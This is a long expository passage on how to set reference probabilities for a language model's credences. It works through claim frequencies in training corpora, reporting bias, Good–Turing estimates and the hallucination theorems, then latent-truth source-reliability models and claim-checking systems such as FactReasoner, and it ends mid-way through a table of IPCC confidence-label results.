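A small model learned to use reliability even at 99%, but slowly. Within 1,000 batches of training, it had memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even after an error. It took about 7,500 batches before a simple classifier could predict from the model's internal state whether the first attribute was correct. At about the same time, the model began to lower its probability for the correct second attribute after an error. A test early in training would therefore have missed the effect.

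Ravfogel and colleagues also explain how the model does this. In their simplest version, the internal vectors for a subject and its usual attribute partly cancel, so the combined vector is shorter when the two match. The model then rescales this vector to a standard length, which strengthens the prediction of the next attribute after a match and weakens it after a mismatch.

In this experiment, the "correct" attribute is the one that most often accompanies the subject. If most texts repeated the same falsehood, a model trained this way would treat the falsehood as correct and would treat accurate documents as unreliable.

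To check whether false statements cluster in real documents, Ravfogel and colleagues used the dataset from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which labels each event mentioned in a document according to whether it happened. Of the roughly 71,000 mentions labelled with certainty, 2.09% were of events that did not happen. If mentions were independent, the probability that two were both of such events would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. For two mentions in the same document, it was 0.0009, about twice as high. So if one mention in a document is of an event that did not happen, the probability that another is too rises from about 2% to about 4%.

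However, these mentions are not necessarily false claims. The annotators judged each event from the text alone. "The army did not attack" mentions an attack that did not happen, but the sentence may well be true. The data show clustering in mentions of events that did not happen, which is only indirect evidence about falsehoods. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the documents as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) assembled the collection from Wikipedia for *MAVEN*.

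Ravfogel and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text. When false sentences came before a question, the model gave the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability than when true sentences did. This fits the idea that the model infers how reliable the text is, but it might just be continuing a pattern of wrong answers. Either way, the reference probability has to account for the prompt's wording. In the artificial example, the right reference is 0.81 for a prompt that names only Churchill and 0.05 for one that first misstates the capital of France.

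### Telling an error from a better inference

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in a claim with a frequency of 0.7 in its training corpus. The model might be exaggerating the majority, in which case its credence is 0.2 too high. Or it might have learned that the sentences supporting the claim come from more reliable sources, in which case 0.9 could be a better inference from the corpus than 0.7.

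Models can learn to favour more reliable sources. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama-2-7B on contradictory biographies of invented people, and some biographies cited invented newspapers. For some people, extra biographies without a source supported one group of newspapers over another by nine to one. For others, the model read one biography from each group, so the two versions were equally frequent. It still tended to favour the version from the group that the extra biographies had supported for other people. When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the preference almost disappeared. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports a similar effect with sources marked by special tags.

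The same model also favoured facts in newspaper style over contradictory facts in novel style in 64% of pairs. Li and colleagues could remove or reverse this preference by changing which style the other biographies supported. The preference presumably came from the model's original training text, in which newspapers may well have been more reliable than novels. The preference is an error if the reference probabilities are based only on the new biographies, but it could be justified if they are also based on the original training text.

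Some signs of reliability have little effect. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that support a false fact and varied how credible the documents looked. Replacing the people and institutions in them with well-known ones, or removing them, made little difference to how strongly the models adopted the fact. Consistency between the documents mattered more. We therefore can't assume that a model with a credence above the claim frequency has weighed its sources.

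Testing the model on new texts produced in the same way as its training corpus can help show whether it departs from the claim frequency because it uses reliability or because it is overconfident. In the example with 20 attributes, always giving the correct attribute its claim frequency of 0.81 results in a log loss of 1.51 bits, where lower is better. A model that uses reliability scores 0.94, and an overconfident model that always gives the correct attribute 0.988 scores about 2.04. If departing from the claim frequency improves the score, the model has learned information from the corpus that the frequency leaves out.

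Another test is to shuffle the claims among the documents and train a new model. This leaves the frequency of each claim unchanged but removes the link between claims in the same document. If the original model's credences differed from the frequencies because it inferred how reliable each document was, the new model's credences should match them. If the gap remains, it has some other cause.

Krestnikov's 59.0% would not pass the first test, because further copies of the same problems would have correct solutions half the time, with no clue as to which half, so no prediction could beat 0.5. Predicting 0.59 instead adds only about 0.02 bits of expected loss per problem, and the higher credence is closer to the mathematical truth. In the corpus with a consistent false rule, a model could predict the text well with a credence of 0.5 in solutions that are all wrong. To judge whether a departure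 from the reference probability brings a model closer to the truth, we need answers established independently of the corpus, as the mathematical solutions are here.

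## Counting facts in real training data

Krestnikov and Ravfogel and colleagues knew how often each claim appeared in their corpora because they had generated the texts themselves. Nobody has such a record for the text used to train an ordinary language model. To count how often that text gives Lyon as someone's birthplace, we have to search billions of words for a claim that writers can express in many ways.

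In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) ran such a search for the facts in BEAR, an existing test of what language models know. Each fact is again a subject, a relation and an object, with a list of possible answers. To test whether a model knows the capital of Uganda, one completes the sentence "The capital of Uganda is" with each possible answer. The model's answer is the one whose sentence it assigns the highest probability.

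The corpus was English Wikipedia as of November 2023, about five billion tokens. A program split the text into sentences, reduced words to their basic forms and ignored capital letters. It then searched for the names of each fact's subject and object, including known aliases, and counted every sentence that contained both. For example, a sentence that mentions both the Boeing 747 and Boeing Commercial Airplanes counts towards the fact that Boeing makes the 747. Because of the aliases, a sentence that calls the company just "Boeing" counts too.

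Christoph and colleagues trained eight models on this text, a small and a medium-sized one for each of four designs. GPT-2 and Llama are transformers, the usual kind of language model, while xLSTM and Mamba2 are alternatives. The table shows how many BEAR questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | Parameters | All facts | Fewer than 1,024 matching sentences | 1,024 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
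| GPT-2, small | 209 million | 28.0% | 26.2% | 83.4% |
| Llama, small | 208 million | 31.0% | 29.1% | 88.7% |
| xLSTM, small | 247 million | 28.1% | 26.4% | 79.4% |
| Mamba2, small | 172 million | 28.6% | 26.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-2, medium | 355 million | 30.4% | 28.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama, medium | 360 million | 34.4% | 32.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM, medium | 406 million | 30.7% | 29.0% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2, medium | 432 million | 32.1% | 30.5% | 81.4% |

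The models answered most questions about frequent facts correctly, but frequent facts are only about 3% of the total, judging by how close the overall results are to those for rarer facts. For each design, the larger model did better on the rarer facts, but size made no consistent difference on the frequent ones.

Christoph and colleagues also fitted a curve for the probability that a model answers correctly when x sentences match the fact:

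F(x) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α,

where a higher α means that the model learns more from each additional sentence. The medium Llama had the highest value, 0.120. Its curve gives a probability of 12% with no matching sentences, 34% with ten and 62% with a thousand. The 12% may come from educated guesses, or from sentences that the program missed. For frequent facts the curve is far too low, since it would need about 3 million sentences to reach the 85.4% that this model actually scored on them. Rare facts presumably dominate the fit because there are so many more of them.

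### From matches to claim frequencies

F(x) is the probability that a model gets a question right, which isn't the credence it should have in an answer. Christoph and colleagues counted only the sentences that support the correct answer, and we would also have to count those that support other answers to get a claim frequency.

Suppose we do this for the birthplace of an invented chemist called Morel, and find 70 sentences that name her together with Lyon and 30 that name her together with Paris. It is tempting to conclude that Lyon has a claim frequency of 0.7. But all of these sentences would count as matches for Lyon:

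- "Morel was not born in Lyon."
- "A rival claimed that Morel was born in Lyon."
- "In the novel, Morel is born in Lyon."
- "Morel gave a lecture in Lyon."

The first denies the claim, the second reports what somebody else said, the third describes a fictional world and the last is about something else. The program also misses sentences that do make the claim. If one sentence names Morel and Lyon and the next says "She was born there", the program counts only the first. It also misses "Morel was born in France's third-largest city", unless the list of aliases includes that description. Paraphrases of the relation, such as "Morel, a native of Lyon", cause less trouble because the program ignores how a sentence connects the two names.

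These errors would matter little if they affected all answers equally. Let a be the share of the Lyon matches that really give Lyon as her birthplace, and b the corresponding share for Paris. The corrected frequency is then

70a / (70a + 30b).

If a and b are equal, they cancel and the result is 0.7. But if Morel worked in Paris, many of the Paris matches will be about her job. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the frequency of Lyon is 63/72, or 0.875. If she worked in Lyon instead, we might have a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, which gives 7/16, or 0.44. A credence of 0.9 is 20 points too high by the raw count, about 3 points too high if she worked in Paris, and 46 points too high if she worked in Lyon. We could estimate a and b by reading a sample of matches for each city. Christoph and colleagues don't report such a check. They assume that their counts are accurate enough to show which facts are more frequent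 than others, which is enough for their experiment.

Ambiguous names are another source of error. "Buffalo" can mean a city, an animal or an American football team. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by working out what each name in English Wikipedia refers to. They used the links that editors had added, a program that uses context to identify what a name refers to (*entity linking*), and another that connects phrases such as "the team" to earlier names (*coreference resolution*). Running the two programs took five days on eight high-end graphics cards.

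To test the result, they searched for passages about 1,000 people, places and other things, and had a language model judge whether the passages really mentioned them. Over 97% did, even for long lists of results. When they searched for the exact main name instead, 84% did, and when they ignored capital letters and included aliases, only 27% did. Christoph and colleagues also ignored capitals and used aliases, but their error rate is probably much lower than this suggests, because they required two names in the same sentence. A sentence that contains both "Buffalo" and the name of the team's quarterback is unlikely to be about the animal.

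Even when names are identified correctly, a passage that mentions a fact's subject and object may not assert the fact. Gottesman and colleagues measured a fact's frequency as the BEAR count does, by counting the passages that mention both. This count still correlated more strongly with their model's accuracy than views of the relevant Wikipedia pages did. Rough counts can therefore help predict which facts a model knows, but they are a poor basis for saying that its credence in a fact is 20 points too high.

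### What writers leave out

Even a perfect count would show only what people write. They rarely mention what their readers already know and often write about unusual things, a tendency known as *reporting bias*. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) cites a finding by Gordon and Van Durme that news text mentions plane crashes far more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may well be more common.

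Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, measured this bias for colours. In Google's collection of phrases from books, "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana". Taken literally, this means "green banana" appears 4.32 times for each "yellow banana", so yellow's share of the two phrases is 1/5.32, or 19%. If we took this share as the reference, a model with a credence of 0.9 that a banana is yellow would be 71 percentage points too confident.

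They also asked people how often each of 521 common objects has each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with the text. In books, writers named a colour directly before the object in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as cars. For objects with one typical colour, the most frequent colour in the text matched people's top-rated colour in only 44% of cases in books and 25% in Wikipedia.

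The human ratings are not exact frequencies either. People rated each colour on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings into shares that add up to 1. Yellow gets 73% for lemons, but this doesn't mean that 27% of lemons are another colour. The ratings are more reliable for showing which colour is typical than for setting a reference probability of 0.73.

If we knew how readily writers mention each case, we could correct for the bias. Let w be the share of bananas that are yellow, and let writers mention the colour of a yellow banana at a rate y and that of a green one at a rate g. The share of "yellow" in the text is then

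wy / (wy + (1 − w)g).

Suppose that 90% of bananas are yellow and the rest are green (an invented figure). A share of 19% then implies that writers mention the colour of a green banana about 39 times as readily as that of a yellow one. But we can only work this out because we assumed w, the number we wanted to learn from the text.

The bias also depends on why people are writing. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that people who write captions for images leave out much of what they can see unless instructed to include it. Birthplaces are probably less affected, because someone recording where a person was born has no obvious reason to mention Paris more readily than Lyon. For the colour of bananas or the risk of a crash, surveys of the world are a better source than training data.

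Models inherit some of this bias. The 14 text-only models that Paik and colleagues tested, all small by current standards, gave colours that correlated more strongly with the text than with the human ratings. But in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3 and PaLM, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias from text alone. Such a model's credence that bananas are yellow might be far above the frequency in its corpus and close to the truth.

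### Facts that appear once or never

Counts are least informative about rare facts. If only one sentence in the data answers a question, its claim has a frequency of 100%, and there is no reference probability if no sentence answers it, because the frequency is 0 divided by 0.

However, we can use counts to estimate the combined probability of all the unseen facts. Suppose we read 1,000 sentences, each stating one fact, and 200 of these facts appear exactly once. According to the *Good–Turing estimate*, the probability that the next sentence states a fact we have not seen is about 200/1,000, or 20%. The statistician I. J. Good developed this estimate from an idea of Alan Turing's and published it in 1953.

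To see why this works, let p be the probability that a random sentence states a particular fact. The probability that this fact appears exactly once in n sentences is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. If we add this up over all facts and divide by n, we get the expected value of the Good–Turing estimate:

Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

A fact is missing from the first n sentences and appears in the next one with probability p(1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the next sentence states an unseen fact is therefore

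Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ.

The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, which is almost 1 for rare facts. The estimate doesn't require us to know how many facts exist or how common each one is, but it assumes that the sentences are independent. If a website copied all 1,000 sentences, every fact would appear at least twice and the estimate would drop to zero, although we would have learned nothing new.

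The 20% is the probability that the next sentence people write will state an unseen fact. We can't use it to work out which unseen facts are true. If 50,000 unseen facts share the 20% equally, the next sentence will state any given one with a probability of 0.000004, even though all of them are true.

### Why a calibrated model generates falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to prove a lower limit on how often certain models generate false statements, or *hallucinate*. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. In its simplest form, it assumes that:

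- The training documents are independent samples from the same distribution of text.
- Each document contains at most one such fact, and all the facts in the training text are true.
- Far more plausible statements are false than true.
- Given the training text, every statement that doesn't appear in it is equally likely to be true, and to appear in new text.
- The model generates text without a prompt.

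Let s be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number n of training documents. Let M be the model's miscalibration, which we will come to below, T the number of true statements and F the number of false ones. With a probability of at least 99%, the share of the model's output that is false is then at least

s − M − 300T/F − 7/√n.

For instance, if s is 0.2, n is a million, M is zero and false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one, at least 19% of the output is false. With only 1,000 documents, the last term is 0.22, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound.

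If 20% of new text would state facts that are missing from the training text, a model that imitates text well has to generate unseen statements about 20% of the time. The training text doesn't show which unseen statements are true, and most plausible statements are false, so most of the model's unseen statements will be false too. A model could avoid these errors by only repeating facts from its training text, but it would then be badly miscalibrated.

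Calibration here means that the statements a model generates with a given probability appear in ordinary text at that same rate on average. For example, the statements that it generates once in a million texts should appear, on average, once in a million ordinary texts. Unlike calibration in the usual sense, this doesn't involve the model's credence that a statement is true. A model might generate Einstein's date of birth once in a million texts while having a credence of 0.999 in it.

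Suppose we ask a model for the birthday of somebody whom the training text never mentions. Ignoring leap years and treating all days as equally common, a rational reader would have a credence of 1/365 in each date. A model that gives every date this probability has perfect credences, but if it answers by sampling a date from these probabilities, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. If we then ask how confident it is in its answer, it can correctly report 1/365. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a model must be overconfident in any claim.

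In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The share of birthdays that appear once is an estimate of the share of questions that will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The birthdays that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

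They stress that this applies to *base models*, which have only learned to predict text. Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, and this can teach it to admit ignorance but make it less well calibrated. The theorem also doesn't explain every error. The title of a published article usually appears in many places, so there is no statistical reason for models to invent titles, but they do.

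### Experiments with facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship on data they controlled. They first used very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. These models learned from 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows this share to stay below 100% because miscalibration rose as well.

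They then trained four larger models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. They trained T5-small normally at first, then repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage. About 28% of the biographies in this experiment appeared only once. The rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%, while miscalibration increased. They suggest that repetition makes a model more likely to generate the statements it has learned best and less likely to generate uncertain ones. In the GPT-2 models, however, repetition in the last stage increased the rate of false statements, and only repetition in the first stage reduced it.

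Miao and Kearns also measured how often the models gave a wrong answer to a prompt such as the start of a sentence about somebody's birthday. In T5-small, this error rate stayed roughly level after the repetition, but kept falling slowly without it. A model can therefore generate fewer false statements without getting better at recalling facts when asked. Neither measure tests the model's credences, since both depend only on whether an answer is right.

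### Whose training data outsiders can search

All these counts require the training text, which only the developers have for the best-known models. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) notes that the exact composition of the data behind ChatGPT and Claude remains undisclosed, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes such nondisclosure as usual. The European Union's AI Act requires summaries of the training data of general-purpose models, but a summary isn't enough to count the sentences about Morel. Downloading a model's parameters doesn't help either, unless the developer also releases the text.

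Some researchers use a substitute for the missing counts. Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *COMPARISONQA*, defined the frequency of an entity (a person or thing) as the number of its relationships in DBpedia, a public database. They then asked the same question about a frequent entity and a rare one, such as two universities. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answered 94% of the questions about frequent entities correctly and 86% of those about rare entities. The number of relationships measures how well known an entity is, but it doesn't measure claim frequency because it doesn't show how many texts support each answer.

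A few groups publish their training text with their models. Gottesman and colleagues list Pythia, OLMo, LLM360, SmolLM and some models from NVIDIA, and have released their own 12 models with the annotated Wikipedia text. They also describe two general tools for searching such corpora. *Infini-gram* finds exact sequences of words, and *WIMBD* ("What's In My Big Data?") can find exact phrases regardless of capitalization. Both tools find strings rather than claims, so they don't solve any of the problems with matching sentences.

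In large corpora, it also takes a lot of computation to identify what names refer to. For OLMo 2, *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counted names in a random 10% of the documents from the first stage of training. A sample like this works well for common facts. If 1,000 documents give a person's birthplace and 70% of them name Lyon, the sample will contain about 100 of these documents, and its estimate will typically be within about 5 points of 70%. But if only ten documents give the birthplace, seven naming Lyon and three Paris, the sample will contain one of them on average, and about a third of the time it will contain none.

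## Combining sources that disagree or state their own confidence

Counting sentences gives each one equal weight, whoever wrote it. A careful reader would also want to know how often each writer is right, and whether the writers found things out for themselves or copied one another.

In the birthplace example, with Lyon and Paris equally likely beforehand, a reader who thought each sentence had a probability of 0.8 of being right reached a credence of 0.996 in Lyon. Now suppose the ten reports come from websites that are each right only 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each of the seven reports of Lyon then multiplies the odds in favour of Lyon by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each of the three reports of Paris divides them by 7/3. This gives odds of

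(7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6,

or a probability of about 0.97 for Lyon. If the seven websites all copied one source, they again count as one. The odds are then (3/7)² ≈ 0.18, and the probability is about 0.16.

The counts are the same in both cases, so a reference that uses only counts can't distinguish them. The claim frequency is 0.7, and the model from the Wikidata experiment, which adds one imaginary sentence per candidate, gives 0.67. A language model's credence of 0.9 in Lyon is 7 percentage points too low if the websites are independent and 74 points too high if the seven copied.

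| Each source is right | Lyon, if all ten are independent | Lyon, if the seven copied one source |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.97 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.996 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.9998 | 0.01 |

We seldom know for certain whether websites have copied, but even a slight suspicion matters. If we thought, before reading the reports, that there was a 1% chance these seven websites shared a source, the probability of Lyon is 0.68 instead of 0.97. With a 10% chance, it is 0.27. The websites' agreement is itself evidence of copying, because seven copies always agree, while seven independent websites of this quality agree only about 8% of the time. If we started at 1%, their agreement raises the probability of copying from 1% to 35%.

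### Estimating reliability without knowing the truth

The calculation so far takes the 70% as given. A *latent truth model* estimates it by treating the truth of each claim as unobserved and jointly inferring which claims are true and how reliable each source is.

It may seem impossible to measure how reliable a website is without knowing any of the right answers, but agreement between websites carries this information. Suppose websites A and B choose between two possible birthplaces for each of many people, and are right with probabilities a and b. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Rearranging gives

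2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Now add a third website, C. Say that A and B agree about 74% of the people, A and C about 66%, and B and C about 62%. The left side of the equation is then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. If we multiply the first two numbers and divide by the third, everything except A's reliability cancels out:

(2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same method, which doesn't require checking birth certificates, gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

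We can use these estimates to weigh the websites against each other. If A gives Lyon, and B and C both give Paris, the odds in favour of Lyon are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or about 0.96, which is a probability of 0.49. The best website's answer almost balances the other two.

The method assumes that the websites do better than chance and make their mistakes independently. The first assumption is needed because 2a − 1 = −0.8 also solves the equation, and would mean that A is right only 10% of the time. The second fails if, for example, B copies everything from A. The two then agree on every person, and each agrees with C on 66% of them, so the calculation gives (2a − 1)² = 1 × 0.32 / 0.32 = 1. A and B therefore appear to be always right, although they are still wrong about one person in ten.

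With thousands of sources, researchers usually fit such a model iteratively. The program starts with a guess at each source's reliability and uses these guesses to calculate a probability for every claim. It then re-estimates each source's reliability from how often that source makes probable claims, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Copying can distort these estimates too, because a large enough group of copiers can be rated reliable just for agreeing with one another.

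*Latent Credibility Analysis* (2013) presents four such models. Earlier programs, known as fact-finders, passed votes back and forth between sources and claims, and could give a source a score of 6, which doesn't correspond to any probability. In the simplest of the four models, each source states the truth with a certain probability and otherwise picks a false answer at random. The other three allow for guesses, honest mistakes and deliberate lies.

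In tests on city populations, book authors, stock predictions and predictions of US Supreme Court decisions, the models could outperform the best fact-finders on all four kinds of claim. Success meant picking the right answer from those available, so a model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.55 did as well as one that gave it 0.97. The results therefore don't show whether the probabilities are accurate enough to serve as references.

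Giving each source a single reliability is also a simplification. A website may be more accurate about chemists than about footballers. If false statements cluster within documents, a mistake in one sentence is also a reason to doubt other sentences in the same document.

### Facts extracted from web pages

Google's *Knowledge Vault*, from 2014, assigned probabilities to facts that programs had extracted from web pages. Extraction adds another kind of error, because the program may misread a correct page. Suppose each person was born in one of two cities, a website gives the correct city 90% of the time, and the program reads the website correctly 80% of the time and otherwise records the other city. The recorded city is right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Attributing all the errors to the website would put its accuracy at 74% instead of 90%.

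Knowledge Vault combined the output of several programs that extracted facts from the web with a prior estimate of each fact's plausibility, based on patterns in Freebase, a large public database of facts. A classifier then learned to compute one probability for each fact from evidence such as the number of pages that contained it and the confidence of the extraction programs.

The Google researchers also used Freebase to label the extracted facts for training and testing the classifier. They labelled a fact true if Freebase contained it and false if Freebase had only other answers to the same question. If Freebase had no answer, they left the fact out. This rule, called the *local closed-world assumption*, treats Freebase's answers to a question as complete if it has any.

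The assumption is reasonable for birthplaces, since each person has only one. It fails where a question has many answers. If a database lists five of the 20 actors in a film, the rule labels the other 15 false. A program that extracted all 20 correctly would seem to be right 25% of the time, and a classifier trained on such labels would learn probabilities that are far too low. The rule also excludes people whose birthplace Freebase doesn't give. They are likely to be obscure, and a reference probability would be most useful for them because a model's credences about them are the most doubtful.

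A later Google method, *Knowledge-Based Trust*, estimates the errors of websites and of extraction programs separately, within one latent truth model. According to the abstract reposted by LISNews, it estimated the trustworthiness of 119 million web pages from 2.8 billion extracted facts. The method reliably recovered the trustworthiness of sources in artificial data, where the right values were known. Its developers also checked a subset of the real pages by hand.

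### Checking the claims in one answer

Recent systems look for evidence about a particular answer instead of building a database in advance. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, describe one that works in four steps:

- A language model splits the answer into atomic claims.
- The language model rewrites each claim so that it can stand alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
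- A search program retrieves up to three passages per claim from Wikipedia, or five from Google Search.
- The language model compares the claims with the passages, and a program calculates a posterior probability for each claim.

In the last step, the language model decides whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. The probability it gives its verdict becomes the score p. Each claim starts with a probability of 0.5 of being true, and each passage with a probability of 0.99. If a supporting passage is true, the claim gets a weight of p for being true and 1 − p for being false. A true contradicting passage reverses these weights. A false passage has no effect on the claim.

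In one of their examples, one passage supports a claim with a score of 0.8 and another contradicts it with a score of 0.9. The first multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by

0.8 / (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 3.88,

and the second by

(0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) / 0.9 = 0.12.

The odds are therefore about 0.47, and the posterior is 0.32. Marinescu and colleagues then add a third passage, which contradicts the second but has no bearing on the claim. This makes the second passage less credible and raises the posterior to 0.59. Their formula gives that result if the contradiction between the two passages has a score of about 0.985. With a score of 0.90, the posterior would be 0.41, and the claim would still be more likely false than true.

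The claims and passages share one joint distribution. *FactCorrector* (2026), which describes the same method, has an example with three claims, six passages and eight links between them. Its nine true-or-false variables have 512 possible combinations. The method has no direct links between claims, so if an answer gives two birthplaces for the same person, each with its own supporting passage, both could get a high posterior unless the language model detects that each passage also contradicts the other claim.

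Marinescu and colleagues tested three versions. The first compares each claim only with the passages retrieved for it, the second with all the passages, and the third also compares the passages with each other. They compared these versions with FactScore, FactVerify and VeriScore, which ask a language model for a verdict on each claim.

One test used 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Each contains about 31 claims, which people had labelled as supported or not. Another test used 1,000 true claims, each with one passage that supports it and one that contradicts it. The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. F1 combines precision, the share of claims rated as supported that are supported, with recall, the share of supported claims that the system finds. The next column gives the average error in the system's estimate of the share of supported claims in each biography.

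| System | Biographies: F1 | Biographies: error in share | Conflicting passages: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| FactVerify | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| VeriScore | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| FactReasoner, own passages | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| FactReasoner, all passages | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| FactReasoner, passages also compared | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

FactReasoner did better than FactScore on the biographies because it compared each claim with more passages. When it compared each claim only with that claim's own passages, it did no better. Comparing the passages with each other made no difference, mainly because most of the links were between passages that agreed.

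The results for conflicting passages are harder to interpret. All 1,000 claims are true, so a system that always answered "true" would get 100%. In the first two versions, a supporting and a contradicting passage with equal scores cancel out, leaving the posterior at 0.5. When the language model detects both relations, the claim therefore counts as true only if the supporting passage gets the higher score. Llama may score that passage higher because it learned the fact in training, or because it detects support more reliably than contradiction. Testing 1,000 false claims as well would help to separate these explanations. With the smallest language model, IBM's Granite 8B, FactReasoner lost its advantage, getting 61% or 62% against FactVerify's 63%.

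None of these tests shows whether the posteriors are calibrated, because FactReasoner counts every claim with a posterior above 0.5 as supported.

### How independent such a reference is

The posterior also depends heavily on which language model supplies the scores. In the first version of the paper, Marinescu and colleagues compared Llama with a much smaller BERT-type model on the same biographies and passages. With Llama's scores, FactReasoner rated 60% of the claims as supported, close to the 62% that humans rated as supported. With the smaller model's scores, it rated 32% as supported, and F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.53.

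This is a problem for anyone checking one language model with scores from another. Suppose both have wrongly learned from similar text that Morel was born in Lyon. The scoring model might then treat "Morel grew up in Lyon" as support for that claim, and the reference probability would contain the same error it is supposed to reveal. The method is still less circular than asking a second model for its credence, because comparing two short texts requires less knowledge than answering the question from memory.

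Where the system searches also matters. On answers to questions from a history forum, FactReasoner with Llama rated 45% of the claims as supported when it searched Wikipedia and 76% when it used Google. If FactReasoner finds nothing relevant to a claim, the claim keeps its initial probability of 0.5. This happened with about nine of the 31 claims in a typical biography. We can't conclude that a model with a credence of 0.9 in such a claim is 40 points too confident, because the 0.5 is only the designers' starting point.

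Copying remains a problem too. Suppose FactReasoner retrieves ten passages about a birthplace, seven for Lyon and three for Paris, and the language model gives each comparison a score of 0.99. In the version that doesn't compare the passages with each other, each passage for Lyon multiplies the odds of Lyon by 50 and each passage for Paris divides them by 50, so the final odds are 6.25 million to one. Marinescu and colleagues allow a lower starting probability for less reliable sources. If each passage starts at 0.7 instead of 0.99, the probability of Lyon is 0.99. This is higher than the 0.97 we calculated above because FactReasoner treats a false report of Lyon as leaving both cities possible, not as evidence for Paris.

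These results stay the same if the seven passages paraphrase one source. The second and third versions of FactReasoner remove duplicate passages, but not paraphrases. The third version also links passages that agree, which makes them likely to be true or false together, but each still counts in full as evidence for the claim. Comparing the wording of passages can't show whether they share a source, since independent reports of the same fact also agree. One would need to know where each writer got the information.

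In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) use a language model to label each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The claim's score is the share of relevant documents that contradict it. With seven documents for Lyon and three for Paris, the score for Lyon is 0.3. The method again uses claim frequency and doesn't estimate reliability. The researchers designed the score to show whether an answer acknowledges disagreement, which requires less than a reference probability does.

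In tests by Liu and colleagues on 2,293 examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash detected about 90% of the conflicts between documents, and about 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. It therefore missed real conflicts more often than it reported false ones, so a reference probability based on its labels would tend to make sources look more unanimous than they are. But of the 50 errors that Liu and colleagues examined, 28 were faults in the benchmark's own labels, such as outdated answers, and 11 came from documents that contradicted themselves.

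Some conflicts in the benchmark also have no single right answer. Two documents may give different populations for Cleveland, Wisconsin, because they were written in different years. A latent truth model that assumes one true population would wrongly lower its estimate of at least one source's reliability.

### When sources state their own confidence

Some sources include ratings of their authors' confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, adds labels such as "high confidence" to many statements in its reports. Its authors choose from five levels, from very low to very high, based on the quality and amount of evidence and how much experts agree. These labels are attractive as a standard for language models because the people who assign them have weighed the sources.

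In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) used ClimateX, a collection of 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth round of reports, each labelled with a confidence level. They removed the labels from 300 of them and asked language models to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence for each sentence. (The reports contain few statements with very low confidence.) To measure overconfidence, they numbered the four levels from 0 to 3 and subtracted the correct number from the model's answer. The table gives some of the results.

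| Who chose the labels | Correct labels | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | +0.03 |
| RoBERTa, trained on other ClimateX sentences | 53.7% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | +0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2% | +0.44 |
| Three people without climate expertise | 36.2% | not reported |

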